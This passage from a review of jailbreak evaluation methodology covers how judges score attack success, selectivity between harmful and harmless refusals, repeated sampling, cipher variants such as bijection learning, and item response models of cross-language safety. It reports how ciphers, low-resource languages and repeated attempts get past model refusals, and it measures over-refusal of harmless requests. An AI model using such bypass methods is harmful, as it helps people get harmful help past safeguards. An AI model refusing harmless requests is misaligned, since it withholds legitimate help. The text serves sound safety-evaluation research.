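| Judge | What counts as a success | Successes | Rate |
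|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | The reply contains no phrase from a list of refusals | 144 of 150 | 96.0% |
| Trained classifier | The reply gets a risk score above 0.5 | 94 of 150 | 62.7% |
| Qwen3 30B with written criteria | The reply is specific and convincing | 4 of 150 | 2.7% |

The third judge uses a formula from StrongREJECT, an earlier benchmark:

score = (1 − *r*) × (*s* + *c* − 2) / 8

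Here *r* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and *s* and *c* rate how specific and convincing the reply is, each from 1 to 5. A reply with *s* = 4 and *c* = 3 scores 0.625, which passes the threshold of 0.5. A reply rated 1 on both scores zero, the same as a refusal.

Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 replies that a scoring model had picked out as Vicuna's most harmful, and found that 31 just translated the request back into English. Such a reply contains no refusal phrase, but it doesn't help anyone carry out the request. The same problem probably explains much of the disagreement between the earlier results for Llama 3.1 8B in Yoruba.

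The lowest figure may be wrong, because nobody checked Qwen3's scores against a full set of human labels. Qwen3 can also give a higher success rate than the classifier. For an attack that hides requests inside a science-fiction story, Qwen3's rate was 37.3% and the classifier's was 0%.

### Selectivity

Even a perfect judge of harmful answers can't tell whether a model recognises harm or refuses everything. Selectivity addresses this by subtracting one refusal rate from another:

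selectivity = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on harmless requests

Selectivity is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones, so a model that refuses everything scores zero, as does one that answers everything. In the 23-language study of harmfulness directions, the three models refused 43.9% of harmful requests and 9.8% of harmless ones in low-resource languages, a selectivity of 34.1 percentage points.

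*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* also compared its own activation-steering method with two existing ones, CAST and AdaSteer, which it adapted to use the same data. The table shows averages over three models and six low-resource languages.

| Method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.9% | 9.8% | 34.1 |
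| CAST | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |
| The study's own method | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |

All three methods made the models refuse more harmful requests, which looks like a safety gain if nothing else is measured. But CAST increased refusals of harmless requests by the same amount, and with AdaSteer the models refused harmful and harmless requests at nearly the same rate. In Burmese, for example, AdaSteer raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusals of harmful requests from 40.2% to 91.3% and of harmless requests from 8.0% to 92.2%.

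Selectivity can still mislead when it is reported alone. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 56% of harmless ones has the same selectivity as one that refuses 34% of harmful requests and no harmless ones, but the first is frustrating to use and the second is dangerous. The score also depends on how hard the harmless requests are to distinguish from the harmful ones. A model can easily tell a request for bomb instructions from a request for a bread recipe, so a high score on such pairs is weak evidence that it handles borderline cases well.

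Garbled replies are also a problem, because a model that answers every request with nonsense has a selectivity of zero, just like one that complies with everything. Akinode and colleagues avoid this by counting deflections separately. Counting them separately for harmless requests too would distinguish most of the cases that look the same in a single number.

### How many attempts?

A model's replies usually vary by chance, so a tester who asks more often finds more failures. If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of getting a harmful answer, the probability of at least one in *K* attempts is:

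P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known comparison that was flawed because one method was given more attempts than the other. A 2023 paper reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one. The new method had 392 replies to choose from for each request, while the older one had a single reply. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time.

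They also found that repeating a request could rival elaborate jailbreaks. They sent each of 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times, using a setting that makes replies very random. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. An earlier study tested 17 jailbreak methods on the same model and requests, and reported a success rate of 88% for the best one. The studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Many of the requests were also fairly mild.

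Nguyen and colleagues got a similar result with a larger set of harmful requests and an ordinary level of randomness. Llama 2 7B refused all 50 requests when they tried each one once. When they tried each one 100 times, half succeeded at least once according to Qwen3's grading, and about 42% did according to an informal reading by one of the researchers.

Suppose a model gives harmful answers in 2% of replies in plain English and 30% in a new code. With ten replies per request, and assuming that all requests are equally difficult, about 18% of requests would get at least one harmful answer in plain English and 97% in the code. The gap grows from 28 points to 79, though the model and its replies are the same. Both the per-reply and per-request rates are legitimate, but researchers have to state which one they are reporting, and the plain-text baseline needs as many attempts as the encoded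 requests.

### Variation within a family of codes

A cipher or code usually has settings, such as how many letters it replaces and how many examples the prompt contains. Papers often report the setting that worked best. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two measures to publish alongside it. The first is the Variant Sensitivity Measure:

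VSM = (best rate − mean rate) / best rate

The first measure is 0 if every setting works equally well and close to 1 if the best setting works far better than the average. The second, Union Coverage, is the share of requests that get a harmful answer in at least one setting.

They tried both measures on bijection learning, the attack described earlier in which the prompt teaches the model an invented code. They used 100 harmful requests and 36 settings, which combined six levels of scrambling with six different numbers of teaching examples. The table gives the unsafe-response rates for Mistral 7B, and its rows show how many of the 26 letters the code changed.

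| Letters changed | 1 example | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 80% | 51% | 70% | 63% | 49% | 95% |
| 8 | 23% | 12% | 12% | 15% | 13% | 12% | 42% |
| 13 | 15% | 2% | 2% | 1% | 2% | 2% | 18% |
| 16 | 24% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 24% |
| 21 | 28% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 28% |
| 26 | 17% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |

The highest rate is 81% and the mean of all 36 rates is 15.9%, so the VSM is (81 − 15.9) / 81 = 0.803. Union Coverage is 100% because every request got a harmful answer in at least one setting. Maple and colleagues conclude that the headline figure of 81% is five times the average rate, yet still understates how many requests are vulnerable.

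The 81% in the grid's top row is not an effect of encoding, though the paper does not draw this conclusion. By the paper's own definition of the settings, that row leaves all 26 letters unchanged, so the model saw the teaching prompt and then the harmful request in ordinary English, much as in CipherChat's condition without a cipher. The 30 settings that do change letters average 6.0%, and the highest reaches 28%.

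Their other two models follow the same pattern.

| Model | Best of all 36 | Mean with no letters changed | Mean with letters changed | Best with letters changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 81% | 65.7% | 6.0% | 28% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 52% | 39.5% | 0.6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 10.3% | 1.2% | 8% |

All three models gave far fewer harmful answers when the requests were encoded. This doesn't mean that encoding made them safer, because small models often can't read such codes. The study had no comprehension check or matching harmless requests to show whether these models could. Mistral's results with a single teaching example are especially odd, because its rate of harmful answers in the heavily scrambled codes fell almost to zero when it got more examples, which should have made the codes easier to read.

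Neither of the proposed measures reveals the problem. Leaving out the six settings without encoding lowers Mistral's VSM only from 0.80 to 0.79, and the values for the other two models barely change either. Union Coverage is more informative when split by row. The settings without encoding succeeded on 95 of Mistral's 100 requests, so encoding was needed for only five. Encoding mattered more for Llama, where it added 12 requests to the 31 that succeeded without it.

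Both measures also depend on the list of settings. If Maple and colleagues had added 36 more settings that Mistral could not read, all with a rate of zero, the VSM would have risen to 0.90. Union Coverage would have stayed the same, but it tends to grow with every added setting that could work, because each one is another attempt. A model that gave harmful answers 5% of the time in any setting, at random, would reach a Union Coverage of about 84% after 36 settings. The fair comparison for Union Coverage across 36 settings is therefore 36 attempts at the same requests in plain English.

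With such a baseline, the two measures work well for tests of form. A low VSM across many new codes would mean that a failure does not depend on a lucky choice of code. High Union Coverage, well above that of the repeated plain requests, would mean that different codes get past the model's refusals on different requests.

### Separating the model, the language and the request

When a model answers a harmful request in Swahili, the model may be weak on safety in general or only in Swahili. Alternatively, the request may be hard to refuse in any language, or its translation may have gone wrong. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang and colleagues separate these possibilities with item response theory, a method from educational testing. Examiners use it to estimate a student's ability and a question's difficulty at the same time. Here the models are the students and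 the harmful requests are the questions:

P(safe) = σ(*α*[(*θ* + *δ*) − (*β* + *γ* + *τ*)])

The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

| Term | What it measures | Varies with |
|---|---|---|
| *θ* | How safe the model is in general | Model |
| *δ* | How much safer or less safe the model is in this language than in English | Model and language |
| *β* | How hard the request is to handle safely in English | Request |
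| *γ* | How much harder this language makes requests in general | Language |
| *τ* | How much harder this request is in this language than the other terms predict | Request and language |
| *α* | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones | Request |

English is the reference, so *δ*, *γ* and *τ* are zero there. Suppose *α* = 1 and a request has *β* = −1, which makes it fairly easy to refuse. A model with *θ* = 0.92, the average in the study, then responds safely in English with probability σ(0.92 + 1) = σ(1.92), or 87%.

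Suppose that in another language *δ* = −0.2, *γ* = 0.3 and *τ* = 0.6. The ability side falls to 0.72 and the difficulty side rises to −0.1, so the probability is σ(0.82), or 69%. More than half of the shift comes from *τ*, which is specific to this request in this language. If the cause is a bad translation, correcting it would raise the probability to 81% without any change to the model. A *δ* of −1.1 alone would also have produced 69%, but the remedy would then be more safety training in that language.

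The data alone can't separate the terms, because a language that is hard overall would produce the same data as one in which each request happens to be hard. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 requests whose difficulty seemed stable across languages and held their *τ* close to zero. They also assumed that most other values of *τ* are small.

They fitted the statistical model to 1.9 million responses. Each of 61 model configurations replied ten times to 315 requests in each of MultiJail's ten languages. A configuration is a language model with a particular setting for how random its replies are, and the 61 configurations came from only 16 models in the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. GPT-5.2 graded the replies and agreed with human annotators on 93% to 97% of a sample of 300.

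Twenty-two of the 61 configurations were least safe in English, the reverse of what mismatched generalization predicts. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Across its configurations, Grok gave unsafe answers to an average of 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether poor comprehension had produced this result by using GPT-4.1-mini to detect signs of incomprehension in Grok's replies. They found such signs in 2.2% of the replies, and after correcting for them, Grok was still 6 to 9 percentage points less safe in English than in each of the low-resource languages. They ran this check only on Grok, so the evidence for DeepSeek and Claude is weaker.

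The reversal also appeared on a second benchmark, XSafety, again in 22 configurations, this time out of 53. These included eight fewer Grok configurations and eight more GPT configurations than on MultiJail. The second benchmark makes it unlikely that MultiJail's particular requests account for the whole effect, but whether a given model is least safe in English evidently depends on the benchmark. Nobody has explained the reversal yet. Grok's low *θ*, averaging −0.36 in the configurations that don't reason before answering, suggests that its safety training was weak to begin with, so it had less safety in English to lose when requests came in other languages.

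The model also helped find faulty test items. Zhang and colleagues found six severe mistranslations among the 50 largest values of *τ*, where about two would be expected by chance. In one, a request about hot-wiring a car had been translated as one about warming up a car, so a helpful answer is not a safety failure, however the judge scores it. The benchmark's makers had used human translators, but native speakers who rated 945 of the translations found problems in 11%, including 40 that were poor or unintelligible.

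Across the whole dataset, though, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in *τ*. Some other large values seemed to come from cultural differences. Native speakers looked at 30 well-translated requests with extreme values and judged that 12 involved something foreign to their culture or sounded less threatening in their language.

These estimates show where to look for the cause of a failure, but not what the cause is. They also depend partly on using English as the reference language. When Zhang and colleagues refitted the model with other reference languages, the lists of the 100 largest values of *τ* overlapped by an average of about 55 requests. That is far more than chance would produce, but it means many requests are unusually difficult only relative to English. A simple table of average results for each request and language predicted the results of a family of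 models left out of the fitting slightly better than the full statistical model did.

The formula isn't specific to natural languages, so a tester could give Base64 or an invented code its own *γ* and a *τ* for each request. The tester would first have to remove replies that show the model didn't understand the request. Otherwise, a code that no model can read would appear to make every model safer.

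Estimating a separate term for each request requires several replies to each request. In simulated data where a single trait determined how safe each model was, that trait accounted for 24% of the measured variation with one reply per request, 73% with ten and more than 85% with thirty. Zhang and colleagues chose ten as a compromise between precision and cost. Repetition matters most in low-resource languages, where models were more likely to refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next.

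### How much could be chance?

A rate of zero in a small test can hide a real problem. In Gaikwad's test of Llama 3.1, none of the 50 English requests in the main group got an unsafe answer. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit such a result reasonably well, and here it runs from 0 to 7.1%. Gaikwad used the Wilson method, which works better than the usual textbook formula when rates are close to 0 or 100%. For zero failures in *n* requests, its upper limit is:

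upper limit = 3.84 / (*n* + 3.84)

With 25 requests the limit is 13.3%. To bring it down to 1%, a tester would need about 380 requests without a single failure.

Small tests are just as imprecise for mid-range refusal rates. In Faruna's benchmark of Nigerian languages, Gemini refused roughly five of the 14 requests in Igala. By the same method, the true refusal rate could be from 16% to 61%. For Yoruba, where it refused about eight, the range is 33% to 79%.

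Confidence intervals of this kind cover only the choice of requests, but training also involves chance. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, took small models that developers had pretrained three times on each of 25 datasets. The three runs differed only in their random starting point and the order of the data. They then gave every model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order, which produced 150 models with 1 billion parameters each.

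In one study, researchers sent each model about 3,200 jailbreak prompts, 20 times each, and measured how often it failed to refuse each one. Results across the prompts had a correlation of 0.984 for models from the same pretraining run, where 1 is perfect agreement. For models from separate runs on the same data, the correlation fell to 0.811. Changing the data as well lowered it only slightly, to 0.779. Which prompts get past a model's refusals therefore depends heavily on chance differences between pretraining runs.

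The data explained 49% of the variation in overall failure rate between models, the pretraining run 32%, and the order of the safety examples 19%. These shares are uncertain, with a range of 12% to 70% for the data. The models were also much smaller than commercial ones, and the prompts were mostly jailbreak templates rather than ciphers.

When a researcher tests whether safety training carries over by training one model on six languages and another on twelve, a difference of a few points between them may come from the training runs rather than the languages. Testing the models on more requests won't resolve this, because each model would keep the quirks of its own run. The researcher has to train several copies of each model.

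Rankings of attacks also often change between models. The most successful of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both models in only 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs. If ciphers behave similarly, the one that works best on a developer's current model probably won't be the one that works best on the next.

### When are two rates comparable?

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that are together enough to make a comparison of success rates meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the two rates to estimate comparable things. In their example, a medical trial compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, a flaw that adding more patients would not fix. Comparing the best of 392 replies with a single reply has the same flaw.

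The second condition is measurement validity, which means that each rate must reflect what it is supposed to measure. A test can fail this condition because its requests aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at a set of ten requests about political activity from one large study and found only one that clearly broke the rules the study was meant to test. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of MultiJail's 315 requests as harmless or mostly harmless.

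Errors by the judge are harder to spot. If *a* is the true unsafe-response rate, the judge will on average report:

measured rate = (share of harmful answers caught × *a*) + (share of other replies wrongly flagged × (1 − *a*))

Chouldechova and colleagues describe an example in which two models each give harmful answers 50% of the time, and the judge classifies about 80% of each model's replies correctly. The judge catches 76% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its other replies, so the measured rate is 46%. For the second model, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. A judge's overall accuracy is therefore not enough to establish that a comparison is fair.

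False alarms matter most when the true rate is low. FAR.AI's judge, described earlier, caught 76.4% of successful replies and wrongly flagged 2.3% of unsuccessful ones. With those error rates, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still appear to do so 2.3% of the time. Rearranging the formula gives a correction:

*a* = (measured rate − share wrongly flagged) / (share caught − share wrongly flagged)

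A measured rate of 20% would then correspond to a true rate of about 24%. The correction depends on accurate error rates, which the tester has to measure separately for each model and form.

Results also need the same denominator to be comparable. In CipherChat, dividing by valid replies instead of all replies reversed some comparisons between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the 79-language study, nine of the ten models changed rank across three ways of calculating the same quantity.

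A single study that compares plain English with another form can meet most of these conditions, because the tester controls the requests, the number of attempts and the denominator. Comparisons between studies rarely meet them, and readers often can't tell whether they do, because papers don't explain how the rates were calculated. The Frontier Model Forum recommends reporting results separately by language, dialect or script, type of harm and method of attack, along with how often raters disagreed about the replies. If researchers also published the individual scores, others could recalculate the rates with a different denominator or number of attempts.
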